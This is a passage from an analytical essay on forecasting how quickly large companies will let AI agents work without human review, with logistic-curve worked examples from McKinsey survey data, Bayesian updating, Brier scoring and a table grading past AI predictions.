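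The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of shared conclusions with some of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. They agreed that AI able to match people at essentially everything would not be a normal technology if companies deployed it soon. Much of the dispute is therefore about when such AI will exist, and the rest is about how long companies would take to hand over work to it.

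### What each side should expect by the end of 2029

Neither side has published numbers for unreviewed agent use in companies, but their arguments imply different growth rates. As an illustration, suppose 2 percent of large companies have broad-scope autonomous agents at the end of 2026. At a growth rate of 0.12, the rate for motors and dial telephones, the share would still be below 3 percent three years later. At 0.5, close to the recent growth in daily AI use, it would be about 8 percent. At 1, which takes a technology from 12 to 88 percent of its ceiling in four years, it would be 29 percent.

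The table sets out what each view implies for the next three years. The entries are inferences from the arguments above.

| Sign to watch | If AI is a normal technology | If agents can be hired like workers |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies with broad-scope autonomous agents | Under 5%, mostly in software and other work that is easy to test and undo | 20% or more, across several departments |
| Time from first trial to unreviewed use | Many months, even with better models | Weeks for most office work |
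| Work for people | More jobs that consist of supervising agents | Fewer people supervising far more agents |
| New firms | A few successes, mainly in software | Visible losses of market share for slow companies in several industries |

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be much weaker if hospitals, banks or insurers let agents make consequential decisions without review within a year of a new model's release, and were still doing so a year later. It would also be much weaker if ordinary companies with old computer systems cut the time from pilot to production from nine months to a few weeks. Fast growth in the use of chatbots, or of agents whose work people check, would not count against the argument because it is consistent with both.

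The opposite view would be hard to defend if agents met professional standards on realistic work and companies still reviewed nearly everything the agents did. It would also be hard to defend if new firms built around agents had the same access to good models as everyone else but grew no faster than their rivals. A slow rise in adoption would not by itself count against it, since Patel attributes slow adoption to agents not being good enough yet.

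That explanation makes the view hard to refute unless its supporters say in advance what "good enough" means. One possible standard is that an agent meets an employer's normal requirements on at least nine in ten tasks from a trial such as Epoch AI's, at a lower cost than an employee. If agents pass that test and the unreviewed share of work hardly changes over the following 18 months, organisations are the obstacle. In Epoch's November 2026 round, no model met the employee standard on any task, so both sides would have predicted today's low level of unreviewed use.

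## Building and scoring a forecast: a worked example

A growth rate becomes a forecast once a forecaster applies it to a question with a date. To keep the arithmetic comparable, both model questions here get the same date, mid-2028:

- Will at least 50 percent of McKinsey's respondents at organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more say they are scaling agents in at least one business function?
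- Will at least 10 percent of companies that size have agents in three or more functions that complete most of their tasks without a person reviewing the action or result first?

### Scaling agents at large companies

In McKinsey's survey, 27 percent of large organisations were scaling agents in 2025 and 40 percent in 2026. The easiest way to extend a logistic curve through these points is to convert each share to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of adopters to companies that could still adopt. On this scale the curve becomes a straight line, so the forecaster adds the same amount for each year. With a ceiling of 100 percent:

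1. Log-odds in 2025: ln(27/73) = −0.995
2. Log-odds in 2026: ln(40/60) = −0.405
3. Growth per year: −0.405 + 0.995 = 0.59
4. Log-odds in 2028: −0.405 + 2 × 0.59 = 0.775
5. Share in 2028: 1/(1 + e^(−0.775)) = 68 percent

With a ceiling of 70 percent, the companies that could still adopt were 43 percent of large organisations in 2025 and 30 percent in 2026. The log-odds are ln(27/43) = −0.465 and ln(40/30) = 0.288, so growth is 0.753 a year and the 2028 value is 1.794. That is 86 percent of the ceiling, or 60 percent of large organisations. A ceiling of 70 percent is plausible because 73 percent of large organisations used agents at any stage in 2026, only slightly more than the year before. If the companies without agents never started, the curve would level off at roughly that share.

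Other assumptions also affect the result. McKinsey ran its 2025 survey from June 25 to July 29, according to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*, so only about ten months separate it from the 2026 survey, and the same rise in less time means faster growth. But early growth often slows. When factories adopted electric motors, log-odds grew only 60 percent as much between 1909 and 1919 as in the decade before.

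| Assumptions | Forecast for mid-2028 |
|---|---|
| Ceiling of 100%, surveys a year apart | 68% |
| Ceiling of 100%, surveys ten months apart | 72% |
| Ceiling of 70%, surveys a year apart | 60% |
| Ceiling of 100%, growth slows as it did for motors | 57% |
| Ceiling of 100%, 95% interval for sampling error | 54 to 80% |

The last row assumes that both surveys had 595 respondents from large organisations, the number Tinkoff and colleagues give for 2026. Sampling error has a large effect because the formula extends the difference between two uncertain numbers over two more years.

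Two points also can't show whether a rise will continue. KPMG's *Q4 AI Pulse*, which reports on a quarterly survey, put the share of organisations deploying agents at 11 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and 42 percent in the third. A logistic curve through those points predicts 64 percent for the fourth quarter. The survey's figure was 26 percent, 38 points lower. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that sells advice on AI, said the fall from the third quarter did not reflect what it saw among leading companies.

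Even a careful series can fluctuate from quarter to quarter. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, from the St. Louis Fed's data service FRED, tracks the share of working hours in finance and insurance for which people use generative AI. From the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, the readings were 7.0, 9.6, 8.4, 11.0 and 9.7 percent. The share rose over the year but fell in two of the four quarters.

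McKinsey may also change its definitions. In 2026, 31 percent of large organisations were scaling software coding agents. If a later survey put coding agents in a separate category, the figure for agents could fall even as companies used more of them.

A reasonable central forecast is 60 percent, with an 80 percent chance that the result falls between 45 and 75 percent. The centre is near the lower of the curve estimates because growth is more likely to slow than to speed up. The width of the range is a judgement, and the range extends below the sampling interval to allow for a stall or a change of definition. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, this range implies about an 80 percent chance that the share reaches 50 percent. The original question was about McKinsey's 2027 report, for which the curves give 49 to 57 percent, so the chance of reaching 50 percent by then is only about 55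 percent.

The results of a large forecasting tournament suggest caution about adjusting such a forecast further by intuition. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that expert forecasters and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier contests) were more accurate than the public but not more accurate than simple algorithms.

The same method gives a very different forecast for smaller organisations, where the share scaling agents went from 21 to 22 percent. The log-odds rise by only 0.06 a year, so the forecast for mid-2028 is 24 percent, with a range of 16 to 35 percent after allowing for sampling error. A forecaster who applied the large companies' growth rate to all companies would therefore predict rapid growth among smaller ones, where the share has barely risen.

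### Broad use without review

No survey has measured broad unreviewed use twice, so a forecaster can't extrapolate a trend. The forecaster can instead estimate it by multiplying three shares: the share of companies that are scaling agents, the share of those that let agents work unreviewed in at least one consequential workflow, and the share of that group that do so for most tasks in three or more functions.

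The middle value for the first share is 50 percent, ten points below the forecast for McKinsey's survey to allow for respondents who are keener on AI than typical companies.

For the second, HFS Research, a firm that studies business services, found that only 22 percent of organisations were comfortable letting agents operate with autonomy across a whole domain or more broadly. Nearly 80 percent had people approve key decisions. In VentureBeat's surveys, between a quarter and a third of companies already let agents make some low-risk changes unreviewed. Companies that are scaling agents are probably ahead of the average, and they have until mid-2028 to relax review further. But organisations that are comfortable with autonomy may not grant it, and the VentureBeat figure covers low-risk changes rather than consequential ones. A middle value of 30 percent allows for these reasons to go higher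 or lower.

The third share can start from McKinsey's figures by function. The shares of respondents scaling agents in each of 11 functions add up to 84 percent, and about 29 percent were scaling them in at least one. Organisations that are scaling agents therefore do so in about three functions on average (84 ÷ 29). A few companies that use agents almost everywhere pull that average up, and a company can scale agents without dropping review. Each function also needs its own record of clean cases. The middle value for this share is 20 percent.

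| Assumption for mid-2028 | Low | Middle | High | Result if only this share changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies scaling agents | 35% | 50% | 70% | 2.1 to 4.2% |
| Of those, share with a consequential workflow that nobody reviews | 10% | 30% | 60% | 1.0 to 6.0% |
| Of those, share that do this for most tasks in three or more functions | 10% | 20% | 35% | 1.5 to 5.3% |
| All three multiplied | 0.4% | 3.0% | 14.7% | |

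The middle estimate is 3 percent of large companies. Changing the input for relaxing review from its low value to its high value moves the result by 5 percentage points, the most of any input, compared with about 2 points for scaling. Better evidence about review would therefore improve this forecast more than another survey of how many companies use agents.

The earlier illustration, which started from 2 percent at the end of 2026, can serve as a rough check. It gives 4.1 percent by mid-2028 at its middle growth rate, and 2.4 to 8.4 percent across all three rates.

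Reaching 10 percent requires both of the last two shares to be high and the first not to be low. Suppose each share has a 25 percent chance of being low, 50 percent of being in the middle and 25 percent of being high. If the three are independent, the chance of reaching 10 percent is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 5 percent. They probably aren't independent, because a much more reliable agent would raise all three. If the third share is high half the time when the second is, and the first is never low when both are high, the chance is 0.25 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. A forecast of 8 percent lies between these two estimates. For the original date, December 31, 2028, the extra six months would raise the forecast to perhaps 10 percent. Both forecasts assume that someone publishes a study good enough to settle the question.

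If the answer turns out to be yes, the most likely reason is very rapid AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists on average gave a 14 percent probability to a scenario in which AI in 2030 outperforms all software engineers and works at the level of highly competent chief executives. Some companies would still review such a system's work, and this question's deadline is before 2030, so 8 percent does not look too low.

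### What a new benchmark result should change

When a new model comes out, the forecaster can ask which of the three shares its results affect. A higher score on a public coding benchmark is weak evidence about any of them, since Hua found no detectable rise in merged work after upgrades that added 5 to 18 points. A result justifies a larger change if it shows either that companies can review fewer cases and still meet the same reliability target, or that agents can do acceptable work on a kind of task they could not do before. The sizes of the changes in this table are judgements.

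| Result | Change in assumption | New middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more points on a public coding benchmark | Unreviewed workflow: 30% to 31% | 3.1% |
| Half as much review needed on companies' own cases | Unreviewed workflow: 30% to 40% | 4.0% |
| Acceptable work in a function where agents used to fail | Three or more functions: 20% to 30% | 4.5% |
| Both of the last two | Both of the last two changes | 6.0% |

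The 8 percent probability needs a separate update, using the odds form of Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the news if the answer will be yes ÷ chance of the news if it will be no)

Suppose the forecaster thinks the necessary review has a 60 percent chance of halving by mid-2027 if the answer will be yes, and a 25 percent chance if it will be no. The old odds are 8 to 92, or 0.087. If the halving happens, the new odds are 0.087 × 60/25 = 0.209, which is a probability of 17 percent. If it doesn't happen by mid-2027, the old odds are multiplied by 40/75 instead, and the probability falls to 4 percent. If the forecaster raises the estimate for good news but never lowers it when expected news fails to arrive, the estimate will drift upwards.

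Under the same rule, a routine gain in benchmark scores barely changes the forecast. Scores will almost certainly rise next year whether or not companies drop review, so the ratio is close to 1.

### Five signs to watch

| Sign | Raises the forecast | Lowers the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Functions in which companies are scaling agents | The average rises well above three | More companies scale agents, but only in software and IT |
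| Human involvement in provider logs | People check a smaller share of actions, and errors do not rise | The share stays flat through several better models |
| Reversals | Companies keep agents unreviewed after a costly mistake | Companies restore review or rehire the staff who did the work |
| Insurance | Insurers sell affordable cover for agents' decisions | Insurers exclude costly decisions by agents that worked as designed |
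| Model releases | New models reach companies on schedule | Developers delay, withhold or withdraw them |

The first four signs mostly affect the question about review. Human involvement can fall because reviewers have good reason to trust the agents or because they are overloaded, so a fall is ambiguous unless someone also measures errors.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, the company he runs, had delayed pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. If adoption at large companies slipped by six weeks, the first curve's figure for 2028 would fall from 68 to 67 percent. The real effect is probably smaller because research continues during the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that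 the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

Longer restrictions would matter more. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates from his model that applying this rule to every improvement from January 2027 would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Lifland estimates that it would cause a delay of about four weeks if it stayed in place throughout.

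Withholding a finished model affects companies more directly than delaying a future one. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. A long pause should lower a forecast that depends on agents doing new kinds of work. But it could help companies relax their review of work that agents already do, because an agent that runs on the same model for a year can build up an unbroken record of clean cases. A pause of a few months is a reason to lower the mid-2028 scaling forecast by a point or two and keep the 3 percent unchanged.

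### How earlier forecasts fared

There are few dated, checkable forecasts about AI agents in companies, and even fewer have come due. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small independent website AI Forecast Ledger, covers 11 forecasts, including some of the best-known claims about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five and judged one correct, a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included forecasts by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

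The site aims to grade the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than average. Its verdicts also depend on how it reads vague claims. It counts Altman's forecast that agents would "join the workforce" in 2025 as a miss, which is right if the phrase means working like an employee. If it means doing some regular work, the forecast arguably succeeded, since 27 percent of large organisations in McKinsey's survey that year said they were scaling agents.

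The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel makes more precise forecasts. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel predicted in late 2025 that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 percent in 2026. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, the level the median expert had expected for 2030. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from April and May 2026, in which experts expected that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

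The panel's closest forecast to company adoption is the share of US working hours that generative AI will assist. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert expected this share to reach 18 percent by 2030, up from about 4 percent in November 2024. That implies a growth rate of about 0.27 a year, faster than motors but slower than the recent growth in daily AI use. The starting point is uncertain, since estimates for 2024 range from 1.6 to 6.6 percent. FRED Blog describes a quarterly tracker of assisted hours across the workforce, which forecasters can use to check progress long before 2030.

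Analysts' forecasts for 2026 can soon be checked. According to Digital Applied's *AI in 2026* (2025), Gartner predicted that 40 percent of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5 percent in 2025. Forrester predicted in *Predictions 2026* that the five leading human-resources platforms would offer tools for managing "digital employees". Both forecasts are about what software companies sell, and a customer can have an application that includes an agent without ever turning the agent on.

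| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher: AI will outperform radiologists, so stop training them | 2021 | Missed. The number of US radiologists rose 17 percent from 2014 to 2023 |
| Altman: agents join the workforce | 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Amodei: AI writes 90 percent of code | 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Gartner: companies abandon at least 30 percent of generative AI projects after a trial | End of 2025 | Met, but the minimum was low |
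| McKinsey's respondents: 32 percent expect AI to cut their workforce | Mid-2026 | 14 percent reported a cut |
| Expert panel: 14 percent on hard programming problems | End of 2026 | Too low. A model soon scored 33 percent |
| Expert panel: 80 percent success on 3.4-hour tasks | End of 2026 | Nearly reached by May |
| Gartner: agents in 40 percent of business applications | End of 2026 | Not yet settled |
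| Forrester: leading personnel platforms manage "digital employees" | End of 2026 | Not yet settled |
| Gartner: companies cancel over 40 percent of agent projects | End of 2027 | Open |
| Expert panel: AI assists with 18 percent of US working hours | 2030 | Open |
| Deloitte's respondents: 61 percent expect most agents to be generally autonomous | 2030 | Open |

The panel's benchmark forecasts were too low, while several prominent forecasts about changes at work were too high. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees a related pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's predictions from 2021. Its technical forecasts mostly held up, including the arrival of agents, but its political and cultural ones mostly did not. Adoption forecasts can also be too low, as US businesses' predictions of their own AI use have been since May 2026. The safest conclusion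 is that a good record of forecasting benchmark scores does not show that someone can forecast what companies will do.

A forecaster can also get a second opinion from an AI system with little effort. In Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as superforecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says it is still unclear how well they handle conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. They are therefore a better check on the McKinsey question than on the second and third shares in the review forecast, which are both conditional. A forecaster can also combine many people's forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that, across about a million settled questions,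 crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were biased in some highly consequential areas.

### Scoring the answer

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a probability forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. On the McKinsey question, someone who forecasts an 80 percent chance that the share will reach 50 percent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who forecasts a 50 percent chance scores 0.25 either way.

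Murphy and colleagues use this score because it rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is 80 percent and says so has an expected score of 0.16 (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64). Claiming 95 percent to sound confident would worsen the expected score to about 0.18, and hedging at 60 percent would worsen it to 0.20. Awarding a prize to only the most accurate forecaster can undermine this incentive, because an extreme forecast can have a better chance of winning than an honest one.

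A single result is weak evidence of skill, especially for unlikely events. If fewer than 10 percent of large companies have broad unreviewed agents in mid-2028, a forecast of 8 percent scores 0.006 and a forecast of 1 percent scores 0.0001. Both look excellent, although the first forecaster thought the event eight times as likely. Asking about several thresholds helps distinguish such forecasters. If the three shares are treated as independent, the chance that at least 5 percent of large companies qualify is about 25 percent, and a forecaster who expects almost no unreviewed use would give a much lower figure.

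The forecaster should also record and score the simplest method's prediction, such as the 68 percent from the first curve. If McKinsey reports 66 percent in 2028, the adjustments that lowered the central forecast to 60 percent will have made it less accurate.
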